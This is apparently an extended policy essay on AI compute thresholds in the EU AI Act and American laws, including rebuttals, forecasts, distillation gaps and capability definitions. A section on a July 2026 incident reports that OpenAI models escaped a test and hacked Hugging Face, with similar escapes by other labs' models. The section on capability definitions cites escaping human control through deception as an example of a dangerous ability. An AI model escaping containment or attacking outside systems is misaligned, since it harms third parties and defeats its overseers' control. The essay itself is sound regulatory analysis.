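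In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025), the European Commission expects the level of capability that counts as high-impact to rise as models improve. The 10^25 threshold does not rise automatically, so a model that passes it in 2026 may trigger the presumption of high-impact capabilities even though it is well behind the best models. The guidelines do not bind providers, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

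### One model through the procedure

Suppose a company in Lyon plans a language model called Larch. Its engineers expect the main training run to take 9 × 10^24 operations. They also plan to use 1.5 × 10^24 operations to write practice problems with another model, and 1.5 × 10^24 for fine-tuning, which is further training that adapts a model to particular tasks. Each stage is below the 10^25 threshold, but the Act adds them together, and the total of 1.2 × 10^25 exceeds it.

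The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the company to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that Larch will pass the threshold. This usually means notifying it before training begins, because developers reserve computing capacity in advance. The notification gives the estimated training compute to two significant figures and explains how the engineers calculated it.

The company can send its rebuttal with the notification. It might submit forecast benchmark scores far below those of the best models, along with details of Larch's design and data. Larch's small margin over the threshold would help, because the Commission considers how far a model exceeds it. The company cannot argue that its safeguards make Larch harmless, because the Commission regards safeguards as a way to manage a risk that still exists. The extra duties apply while the Commission reviews the rebuttal.

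If the Commission accepts the rebuttal, Larch leaves the systemic-risk class on the day the company learns of the decision. The company must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission may still designate Larch later. If the Commission rejects the rebuttal, the Lyon company has the same duties for Larch as OpenAI has for its largest models.

Suppose a rival's model, Alder, took only 4 × 10^24 operations to train but scores as well as the best models. The presumption does not apply, and the rival has nothing to notify. The Commission could designate Alder under Annex XIII, and the extra duties would start when it told the rival. Six months later, the rival could ask for a reassessment if it had new reasons. Article 52 offers no such reassessment to Larch, which was classified by its training compute. Its provider can object only once, at notification,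 although the frontier will move further ahead of Larch every year.

### What counts towards 10^25

Under the guidelines, a provider generally counts all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities. If it generates 100 practice problems and trains on the best 10, it counts the computation used to generate all 100. If it builds on the weights of an existing model, it counts the computation used to train that model. It can leave out computation used for safety tests, failed experiments, and generating practice data that is publicly available.

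The count can also leave out the compute used to train the parent model in distillation, a technique in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs. This is probably the most important exclusion, because a distilled model can inherit much of its parent's ability while its provider counts only the operations used to generate those outputs and train the smaller model. Clusters created a similar gap in the old export rules. The Commission has partly closed the distillation gap by treating later versions that a company derives from its own model as the same model. If a different company does the distilling, the Commission can reach the resulting model only through designation.

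A provider may estimate training compute by any method, as long as the figure is, in its best judgement, accurate to within 30 per cent. A model reported at 8 × 10^24 may therefore have used as much as 1.04 × 10^25. A provider whose estimate falls below the threshold must keep monitoring compute throughout the model's development.

### The 10^23 indicator and the one-third rule

The guidelines also use compute to help decide whether a model is general-purpose at all. The Act's definition requires "significant generality" and competence at a wide range of distinct tasks, which a small company would find difficult to check. As an indicator, the Commission counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The preamble to the Act describes models with a billion or more parameters (the internal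 numbers that training adjusts) as typically general-purpose, and training a model of that size takes about 10^23 operations. The Commission had consulted on a lower figure, but raised it after deciding that some of its example models, which universities and non-profit groups had trained purely for research, were not the kind the Act was meant to cover.

A model's actual abilities override the 10^23 compute indicator in deciding whether it is general-purpose. A model trained with 10^24 operations does not qualify if it can only transcribe speech, while a model trained with fewer than 10^23 does if it can competently do many things. The Commission called compute "an imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities, and said it would keep looking for alternatives.

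A third threshold applies to companies that modify other companies' models. A company becomes the provider of a new model if its modification uses more than one-third of the compute that trained the original. Anyone adapting Larch would reach that point at 4 × 10^24 operations. The Commission chose a fraction because training a large model on a given amount of data takes more operations than training a small one on the same data, so a fixed number would treat the same change differently depending on the model's size. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute, it uses one-third of 10^25 for a model with systemic risk and one-third of 10^23 for any other.

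The Commission acknowledged that few modifications in 2025 used enough compute for the rule to apply, and said the rule was mainly for the future. The rule's weakness is that it uses compute to judge whether a modification is significant. A modification that removed a model's safeguards with little compute could matter far more than one that used a lot of compute to teach it Portuguese, but the rule would not cover the first.

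### Which models the line catches

Legislators did not explain in the Act how they derived 10^25, but in 2023 the threshold fairly clearly separated a handful of models from everything else. The largest model that year was Google's Gemini Ultra, at an estimated 5 × 10^25 operations. OpenAI's GPT-4 is the other 2023 model that outside estimates usually put above the threshold. By the figures in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025), models within a factor of ten of Gemini Ultra used about 1.22 × 10^26 operations in total. Subtracting Gemini Ultra's share leaves 7.2 × 10^25, enough for at most seven other models above 10^25.

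Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, estimated that by April 2025 about 30 publicly available models were above 10^25 and two were above 10^26. Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning, working at the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecast how many there would be by the end of 2028.

| Threshold | April 2025 | End of 2028 (median) | End of 2028 (90% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | About 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
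| 10^26 | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

They started from the total computing used for AI and worked down to individual models. They had two estimates of how fast that total was growing, 3.4-fold and 6.3-fold a year. They gave the lower one three times the weight, because it was based on a more detailed analysis, and arrived at 4.1-fold. They then assumed that 40 per cent of the total would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in 2027 and 2028.

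Kumar and Manning then divided the training compute among models of different sizes. In the data for 2017 to 2023, models ten times larger together received roughly ten times as much compute, and they assumed this would continue. They also assumed that the largest model would take between 5 and 50 per cent of each year's training compute, with lower shares more likely from 2025 as more companies train very large models. In a simulation, they drew models at random until each size band had used up its compute, then counted the models above each threshold.

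The growth rate matters a great deal, and they call their weighting of the two estimates subjective. Their data came from Epoch AI's list of notable models, which leaves out many smaller ones, so they consider their medians closer to a lower bound. They stopped at 2023 because the list for 2024 was still incomplete.

The forecast counts models whether or not the Act covers them. Developers might sell some models only in China, or keep them out of Europe to avoid the rules, which would make the forecast too high for the EU. Companies that modify models could raise the number of covered models. Kumar and Manning were also unsure whether the Act would cover image and video generators, but three months later the Commission included them in its indicator.

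They also tested a relative threshold, which would cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest training run so far. Their median forecast was that it would capture 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with a 90 per cent range of 6 to 35. Under the fixed thresholds, each year adds more models than the year before. A relative threshold would also be closer to the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities, which is itself relative. But a developer could not work out whether it was covered without knowing how much compute its rivals had used, which rivals often keep secret.

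### The argument over updating the number

Pressure to change the threshold began before the chapter applied. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported on 30 July 2025 that France and Germany wanted a higher number to reduce the burden on their own companies. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The Commission planned to brief governments in September and preferred to keep the question separate from its wider effort to simplify EU digital law. In October the European Commission (2025) published six studies by outside experts, including one on compute thresholds, one on identifying high-impact capabilities, and one on using a model's reach as a criterion.

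An internal Commission note from early 2026 made a review of the compute threshold one of the year's priorities and lowered the priority of work on the criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Experts and governments had asked for a change to the threshold, and tens of models were likely to pass it within months, but the Commission had not committed to a change by 9 April, as Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. In May the EU amended the Act, mainly to postpone its rules on high-risk uses of AI. As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have adopted a delegated act changing the threshold.

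Article 51 mentions two developments that might justify changing the threshold. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, and more efficient hardware is a reason to raise it, because ordinary companies can afford more operations. France and Germany's proposal would help companies whose models are well behind the best. But a model that could help somebody cause serious harm in 2025 will still be able to do so in 2028. Raising the threshold makes sense only if the Commission also designates efficient models that fall below it, and that requires good criteria. Setting the number before the criteria would repeat what American officials did with MTOPS.

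### Designations and the Scientific Panel

The Commission does not appear to have announced any designation by early December 2026, although some websites have reported that it has designated particular models. Article 52 requires it to publish a list of models with systemic risk, from which it may omit confidential information, but it does not appear to have done so. The class can still have members, because a model above the threshold enters it automatically. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, clearly treats some models as members. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the formal questions it sent on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its enforcement powers, included an additional set for providers of models with systemic risk.

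The panel whose alerts can lead to a designation is also new. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the panel's 60 independent experts in June 2026 and included model classification among their subjects. The panel held its second regular meeting, the first in person, on 23 November, according to the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. It does not appear to have published a view on the threshold or issued a public alert.

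### The case for leaving it alone

A fixed number gives companies certainty, the stated aim of the guidelines in the European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). A developer can work out whether a model will cross the threshold before it spends anything on training, whereas it can run benchmarks only once the model exists. It can also plan several years ahead, which American computer makers could not do under the MTOPS limit.

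The threshold is also easy to apply. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*) and could not have tested every general-purpose model to find the dangerous ones. A compute threshold sorts models initially without testing them, and the rebuttal procedure makes the provider gather the evidence if the sorting is wrong. On this view, an outdated threshold does little harm, because weak models above it can leave the class and strong models below it can be added by designation.

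This is a good argument for a numerical threshold, but a weaker one for keeping it at 10^25 indefinitely. If Kumar and Manning's median estimate is right, the threshold will cover more than four models for each current member of the evaluation unit by the end of 2028, and each rebuttal takes staff time to assess. The rebuttal and designation procedures also work only if officials use them, and there is no public evidence yet that officials have accepted a rebuttal or designated a model.

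The threshold also depends on honest reporting. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a November letter to EU leaders from three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. They pointed out that the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims such as compute use. Changing the threshold would not remove this reliance on self-reporting.

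### The dates

The EU adopted the 10^25 threshold in June 2024. The first misfit dates from July 2025, about one year after adoption and a year and a half after the political agreement of December 2023. Governments and experts were already calling for a revision then, days before the chapter containing the threshold began to apply. Nobody had repaired the misfit by early December 2026, more than 16 months after it appeared.

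The July 2025 date rests on doubts about the threshold rather than on a model it demonstrably misclassified, so it is weaker evidence than the Power Macintosh G4 was for the export limit. An accepted rebuttal, or the designation of a model below the threshold, would give a firmer date.

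## The American 10^26 training-compute threshold

American legislators have set their training-compute threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times Europe's. The number began as a stopgap in a presidential order, and three states have since written it into statutes. None of these statutes lets a developer show that its model is weaker than its compute suggests, or lets officials add a strong model that falls below the threshold, so the number matters more than it does in Europe.

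### A stopgap in an executive order

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI. An executive order directs federal agencies, and a later president can cancel it. This one used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industry and national defence, to require companies to report the most powerful models they were training or planning to train, and to share the results of safety tests with the government. The order described these models mostly in words, as general models that could do well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, such as helping a non-expert make biological weapons. It told the Commerce Department to define the technical conditions for reporting and keep them up to date. Until the department set these conditions, companies had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

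The order set a much lower threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. It also covered computing clusters that could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second. At full speed, such a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in about twelve days. Unlike the old export rules, the order treated machines in one data centre, joined by a fast network, as a single cluster.

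Nobody had trained a model that large, and outside estimates put even Gemini Ultra at about half the threshold. Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, an essay from August 2026, finds no strong technical basis for the threshold and identifies xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, as the first model to pass it. President Trump had revoked the order on 20 January 2025, so on those estimates no developer released a model above the threshold while the order was in force, although companies did have to report training they were only planning.

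In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent reporting rule to replace the stopgap, with the same threshold, but never finalized it. As Kumar and Manning note, the AI Diffusion Framework, a federal export rule of January 2025, also used 10^26 to identify "controlled models". The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw that rule as well, but by then state legislators had adopted the number.

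### California's vetoed bill

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill would have required developers to take precautions against catastrophic harm before training a covered model. Early drafts used a training-compute threshold of 10^26 operations, along with a clause on models of similar performance. They would also have set up a Frontier Model Division in the state's technology department. According to the California Legislature's summary of one draft, a senior officer of the developer would have had to certify compliance to the division every year, under penalty of perjury.

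Wiener then added a cost test to reassure smaller companies. The final text covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and the computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A company that fine-tuned a covered model was responsible for the result if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million.

The compute and cost tests would have diverged as computing became cheaper. Suppose that 10^26 operations cost $100 million in 2024 and that computing became 30 per cent cheaper each year. By 2027 the same training would cost about $34 million, so a developer would need about 2.9 × 10^26 operations to reach $100 million. The cost test would therefore have raised the effective compute threshold, although better training methods call for lowering it. It would have spared companies whose models passed 10^26 only because computing had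 become cheap, but it would also have missed more models that were dangerous despite being cheap to train.

According to the California Legislature's summary of a late version of the bill, the Government Operations Agency would have issued regulations updating the definition of a covered model by January 2027 and every year after that, subject to a board's approval. The agency could have changed the compute figures but not the $100 million, which would have risen only with inflation.

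Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous. This criticism of compute as a proxy applies equally to the law that Newsom signed a year later.

### SB 53 and the states that copied it

Wiener also introduced SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model (a general model trained on broad data) trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes operations the developer uses for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good answers) and other material changes.

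Newsom signed the Act in September 2025. It requires anyone who trains a frontier model to publish a report when releasing it and to tell the state about critical safety incidents. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million, counting their affiliates, must also publish a safety framework and more detailed reports.

During the summer of 2025, legislators narrowed the bill and made it harder to update. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, the July version would have let the state's attorney general change the definition of a "large developer" by regulation, so that the bill would keep up with technology. By September, according to another Assembly analysis, legislators had raised the revenue test and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. They also removed the attorney general's proposed power to change the definition. The Department of Technology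 will instead advise legislators on the Act's scope from 2027, according to the California Legislature's analysis. Legislators knew that the definition might stop fitting, and wrote in one of the Act's findings (California Legislature, *California SB 53*, 2025) that models from smaller companies or "behind the frontier" might come to pose catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

New York went further at first. Its RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost of more than $100 million. It also covered any model distilled from one of these at a computing cost of more than $5 million. In March 2026 New York replaced both provisions with California's wording, so the law no longer addresses distillation.

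Illinois then passed SB 315, which matches California's definition. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft in the US House of Representatives, matches it too. Matching definitions spare developers from working out which state covers which model, but an error in the threshold then affects every state that copied it.

| Text | What it covers | Who may change the number |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (October 2023, revoked January 2025) | Models above 10^26, or above 10^23 if trained mainly on biological sequences | The Commerce Department |
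| SB 1047 (vetoed September 2024) | Models above 10^26 that cost over $100 million; fine-tuned versions from 3 × 10^25 that cost over $10 million | The Government Operations Agency, yearly |
| SB 53 (September 2025) | Models above 10^26; extra duties for developers with revenue above $500 million | The California legislature, with advice from the Department of Technology |
| RAISE Act, as signed (December 2025) | Models above 10^26 that cost over $100 million; models distilled from them that cost over $5 million | The New York legislature |
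| RAISE Act, as amended (March 2026) | As SB 53 | The New York legislature |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | As SB 53 | The Illinois legislature |

The executive order let an agency change the threshold, and SB 1047 would have done the same. The statutes in force leave changes to legislatures. This avoids the disputes over agency power that *Loper Bright* made harder for federal agencies to win, but legislation is usually the slowest way to correct the threshold.

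### What 10^26 bought in 2023 and what it buys now

If better training methods cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of r each year, performance that took 10^26 operations at the start takes 10^26 ÷ r^t operations after t years.

Two estimates of r come from overlapping groups of researchers. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 on two standard tests of predicting text. It found that the compute needed for a given score halved about every eight months, or fell a little under threefold a year. The range for the halving time was 5 to 14 months. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) used a statistical model to place many tests and models on one scale, because models soon get nearly everything right on any single test. It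 estimated that the compute needed for a given ability falls about sixfold a year.

| Time since October 2023 | Compute needed if it falls threefold a year | Compute needed if it falls sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 year | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2 years | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 3 years | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

At these rates, a developer in October 2026 could match the performance that required 10^26 operations in 2023 with between 1/27 and 1/216 of the compute. The lower figure is about five times the European Commission's 10^23 indicator for general-purpose models. The required compute fell below Europe's 10^25 threshold after 2.1 years at the slower rate and 1.3 years at the faster one.

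These are averages over many models, and neither rate necessarily holds for every ability. Predicting text, for example, is a different ability from helping someone make a weapon. The equivalence also concerns a level of performance that nobody had reached in 2023, so the drafters could not have known whether it was dangerous.

The right threshold depends on the law's aim. If the aim is to cover any model above a fixed level of danger, the threshold has to fall as methods improve, and by this arithmetic 10^26 is now between 27 and 216 times too high. If the aim is to cover the most advanced models at any given time, the threshold should follow the compute that leading developers use, which may rise. American drafters used the word "frontier", which suggests the second aim, but wrote about mass casualties and billion-dollar damage, which suggests the first. A fixed threshold can serve both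 aims only while the dangerous models and the most advanced models are the same.

### Anthropic's figures

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train (Kaplan, 2026). Until then, people outside the AI companies had assumed that leading models were well above 10^26. Kaplan said that public estimates of the Claude models' training compute had typically been too high. In his view, better algorithms had contributed most to the recent growth in capabilities, although compute was still perhaps the most important resource for research.

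*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum post, relays a clarification from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that the figure includes the reinforcement learning that follows the main training run, which makes it comparable with the total that SB 53 counts. Another commenter replied that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more. One model above 10^26 is enough to make Anthropic a frontier developer, and the company would still need a safety framework. But the duty to publish a report on release applies to each frontier model, so California does not require one for a Claude model below the threshold, even if that model was the most capable in the world.

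The disclosure also makes counts of models above a compute threshold less reliable. Outsiders sometimes know how many chips a developer used and for how long, but often they have to infer compute from a model's price, speed or test scores. If a developer has unusually efficient methods, an estimate based on test scores will be too high, and the error grows as those methods improve. Forecasts that start from such estimates have the same error, so Epoch AI's projection of roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030 may be too high. The Center for Data Innovation used that projection to argue that the threshold will soon cover too many models. Epoch AI concluded that any rule based on compute would have to cope with a large number of models or raise its threshold over time. If other developers are as efficient as Anthropic, the more urgent problem is that the threshold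 covers too few models.

It is unclear how far this extends beyond Anthropic. Anthropic also had a stake, since it had already proposed a lower threshold. But its own records are the best evidence available of how much compute it used, and a company that wanted to avoid regulation would have had little reason to point out that the law did not cover its models.

Many proposals for international agreements on AI rely on monitoring large clusters, on the assumption that only large clusters can train dangerous models. According to the forum post, if frontier models need less than 10^26 operations, smaller and less visible clusters might soon be enough to train such models.

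### The Hugging Face incident

A serious incident in July 2026 seemed to be a direct test of California's SB 53, but it did not trigger the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). A California Assembly committee paper says that between 9 and 13 July, two OpenAI models, one already public and one unreleased, escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI disclosed the incident itself. Constantin adds that Anthropic and Meta reported similar escapes within days, and that these did not trigger the law either.

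At a state hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. He was referring to the threshold for reporting incidents, which depends on what happened rather than on the model's size, so his remark does not show that the 10^26 compute threshold excluded the hack.

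Most of the incidents that SB 53 requires developers to report involve death, injury or harm from a catastrophe, and the Hugging Face hack caused none of these. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around controls, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, but the state evidently did not think the hack qualified. The compute threshold may have mattered too, because OpenAI has not published the training compute of the two models, and the Act does not cover models below 10^26. But the incident would have gone unreported even if both models had been above the threshold.

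*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports Wiener's view that Newsom should have signed the earlier bill, SB 1047. That bill used the same 10^26 threshold as SB 53 but added a cost test, so it would have covered fewer models. Its definition of a safety incident was wider, though, because it included a model acting on its own in a way that increased the risk of serious harm, even if nobody had yet been hurt. If Wiener is right that SB 1047 would have worked better, the reason is its definition of an incident.

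On 21 August, OpenAI published a proposed amendment that addressed the same gap. The company had opposed SB 53, but now asked California to cover frontier models during training and evaluation. It also asked that incidents include conduct that could bypass another company's security and compromise its confidential information. Constantin's account of the request mentions no change to the compute threshold. *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (Holtzclaw, 2026) reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the hack on 16 November, claiming that its products lack adequate safeguards.

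### Proposals to lower the line

Two days after the lawsuit, the state published recommendations for stronger rules. They include state safety standards for all AI companies, independent testing at every stage from training to deployment, and a power to shut down dangerous models in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to work with the legislature on the recommendations from January, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

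The first bills appeared on 7 December. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes AB 1, introduced by Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, as SB 53 with outside evaluators inside the companies, real enforcement and a threshold of 10^25. That threshold would match Europe's, but by the arithmetic above it would only partly restore what 10^26 meant in 2023. At the slower rate of improvement, 10^25 operations in late 2026 achieve as much as 2.7 × 10^26 did three years earlier, and at the faster rate as much as 2.2 × 10^27. Even the lower threshold would therefore miss many models more capable than those the executive order was written to catch.

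Anthropic had already proposed 10^25 for federal law, in a draft bill that circulated in Congress in October. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, attacked it on X. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reprints the opening of his post, in which he wrote that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage startups, although some of its ideas could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, Sacks objected on 30 November that 10^25 is about a hundredth of the roughly 10^27 used to train leading models, and that compliance costs would be harder for small developers to bear than for their richest rivals.

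Four days later, Kaplan's figures weakened part of this argument. If some models that advanced the frontier used less than 10^26, they are within a factor of ten of the proposed line. The part about small companies depends on whether a law has a second test. Under a revenue test like California's, a startup that trained a model above 10^25 would face only the lighter duties, or none. Without a second test, Sacks's prediction is reasonable. At SB 1047's price of $100 million for 10^26 operations, 10^25 would cost about $10 million, which a well-funded startup can afford, and the price will fall.

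Sacks and Anthropic also want the threshold for different purposes. Sacks wants it to identify the leading companies, but many ordinary models will pass 10^25. Anthropic wants a threshold that dangerous models cannot easily stay below, and 10^26 is too high for that. A revenue test addresses Sacks's concern better than keeping the compute threshold high, because it lets a law lower that threshold without covering many more companies.

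### Compute as a first filter

The best-known defence of compute thresholds gives them a smaller role than American statutes do. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue that regulators should use compute to choose models for closer scrutiny, such as evaluations and risk assessments, and then use the results to decide which safeguards a developer needs. Compute can be calculated before training starts, and regulators can check it using records of chips and time. Because compute is expensive, a high threshold leaves most developers unaffected. They also recommend updating the threshold and adding other measures as the technology changes.

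Sara Hooker, who then ran the AI company Cohere's research laboratory, argued the opposite in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Hooker wrote that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so a fixed number chosen today is likely to fail. Better data can let a small model outperform a larger one. Developers can also improve a finished model by giving it tools, access to documents or more time to reason, which adds little or nothing to its training compute. Hooker recommended thresholds that move with the distribution of models being released, combined with an index of other risk measures. Cohere sold smaller models than the leading companies and had an interest in how regulators treated size, but the events of 2026 have largely supported Hooker's technical argument.

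Both sides want a threshold that changes and is supplemented by other measures, so they disagree mainly about whether compute is good enough to serve as the first filter. That depends on which mistakes the filter makes. It should be set low, because a second stage can release harmless models that the filter catches, but dangerous models that it misses never reach the second stage. The European threshold roughly follows this design. The American statutes set the line ten times higher and have no second stage. Heim and Koessler make a good case for compute as a first filter, but their argument does not justify SB 53's use of it without a second stage.

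Distillation, in which a model learns from the outputs of a larger one, makes training compute a worse filter wherever the threshold is set. SB 53 counts the compute a developer uses to work on an existing model, but its wording does not clearly cover the compute that trained the larger model. Distillation leaves a gap in Europe's count too. The Center for Data Innovation also points to techniques that shrink a finished model while keeping much of its ability, such as storing its internal numbers less precisely or removing some of them.

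The other is inference compute, the computing a model uses when it answers a question. Newer reasoning models work through a problem in many steps before answering, and generally do better on hard problems when they can take more steps. The same model can therefore be more or less capable depending on how much computing the user devotes to each answer, while its training compute stays the same. A developer can also run many copies at once and have them work together, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

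As with export controls, a threshold can become outdated because of its number or its unit. When better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability, legislators can lower the number. Distillation and inference-time compute make training compute itself a poorer measure of capability, which a lower number doesn't fix. Moving the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations would still miss a distilled model trained with 10^24, just as raising the MTOPS limit did not solve the problem of clusters.

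### Regulating the company

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued that the law should regulate the companies that do the most advanced AI development instead of models, and identify those companies by something like their annual spending on research and development. Bank regulators similarly supervise the whole institution instead of each loan.

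They had two main reasons. First, a definition based on models becomes outdated with each improvement in training methods, while the companies that spend enormous sums on AI change more slowly. Second, many of the risks arise inside a company before a model is on sale, such as when a model is stolen or the company uses an unreleased one for its own research. The Hugging Face incident fits the second reason, because one of the two models was unreleased. Under a company-based law, the state could have asked OpenAI about its internal testing without first finding out how large each model was. Ball has since joined OpenAI, according to the list of contributors in the Carnegie report Ziosi and colleagues (2026), *Trust but Verify*.

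A company-based definition can also miss dangerous models. A small laboratory might produce one cheaply, perhaps by distilling a larger model, and the law would not cover it because the laboratory spent little. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that risk in return for leaving small companies alone. Better methods widen this gap, as they do for compute thresholds, though they affect a company's total spending more slowly than the cost of any one model.

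SB 53 is already partly company-based, since its $500 million revenue test decides who must publish a safety framework. Revenue is easy to check, but a company can raise large sums before it has any. Safe Superintelligence, co-founded in 2024 by a former OpenAI chief scientist, raised billions of dollars in its first year without selling a product. A company like that could train a very powerful model and still fall below SB 53's revenue threshold.

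A proposed ballot measure, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, tried to avoid this problem with several tests: a valuation above $10 billion, more than $1 billion raised for AI, more than $500 million a year in research spending or in AI revenue, training above 10^26 operations, and more than 500 employees working on AI. A new commission could have adjusted the compute figure. A company also had to control systems above a capability level that the commission would set (Legislative Analyst's Office, 2026). Using several tests makes a definition harder to evade but gives companies more to dispute, and this one still relied on a commission to judge capabilities.

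SB 27, which Senator Josh Becker introduced on the same day as AB 1, uses compute differently to regulate companies. According to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*, large frontier developers would have to publish monthly, independently verifiable reports on how they divide their computing between reducing risks, research and serving customers. The bill would also cap the compute they use to build more capable systems. Mowshowitz, who supports it, says the government would decide how these caps change over time. A cap on a share of a company's computing does not become outdated as computing gets cheaper, but better algorithms would still let the company make more progress within that share, so the state would have to keep adjusting the cap.

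Americans still disagree about whether any of these thresholds should trigger more than disclosure. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can. On that view, a badly placed threshold does little harm, since a company covered by mistake only has to publish documents. The harm would be greater if AB 1 or SB 27 passes, because misclassification would then affect which companies must accept on-site evaluators or slow down research.

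### The dates

| Text | Adopted | First clear misfit | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 in Executive Order 14110 | October 2023 | None by the time President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 | Not needed |
| 10^26 in California's SB 53 | September 2025 | December 2026: Anthropic says that some models that advanced the frontier used less | Not repaired; AB 1, introduced on 7 December 2026, would lower the number |

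SB 53's definition lasted about 14 months, and the 10^26 threshold lasted a little over three years from its first appearance. Both periods are counted to December 2026, when Anthropic documented the misfit. The definition had already failed by then, since the models in question came out earlier that year. The Hugging Face incident in July 2026 does not establish an earlier end date, because SB 53's narrow list of reportable incidents explains why it went unreported, and nobody has shown that either model was below the threshold.

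## Definitions based on what a model can do

A compute threshold stops working when developers learn to get the same ability from fewer operations. A capability definition doesn't have this problem because it describes the ability itself. The Institute for Law & AI argues in *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* that such a definition is therefore more likely to last. Governments have written several capability definitions, and AI companies have written others into their safety rules. These definitions differ mainly in whether the ability they describe stays at a fixed level or rises as models improve.

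### Fixed and moving levels of ability

Executive Order 14110 used a list of dangerous tasks. Its main definition, which the 10^26 stopgap stood in for, covered any large general model that showed "high levels of performance" at tasks posing a serious threat to security, the economy or public health, and any that "could be easily modified" to do so. The order gave three examples:

- making it much easier for non-experts to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
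- enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting security flaws automatically;
- escaping human control through deception.

A model met this definition even if its developer released it with safeguards against the dangerous uses. The required level of ability was fixed, so a model that could help an amateur make a nerve agent would be covered in 2033 as well as 2023, however ordinary such models had become. But the order also required at least tens of billions of parameters, so it would not have covered a smaller model with the same abilities.

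California's SB 1047 set a capability threshold by comparison with models trained in 2024. The draft that the state Senate passed in May 2024 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered models trained with enough compute that they "could reasonably be expected to have similar or greater performance" to a model trained above 10^26 "in 2024". Performance was to be compared on common benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. As training methods improved, a developer would need fewer operations to match the 2024 model, so the clause would have covered smaller and smaller training runs without an amendment.

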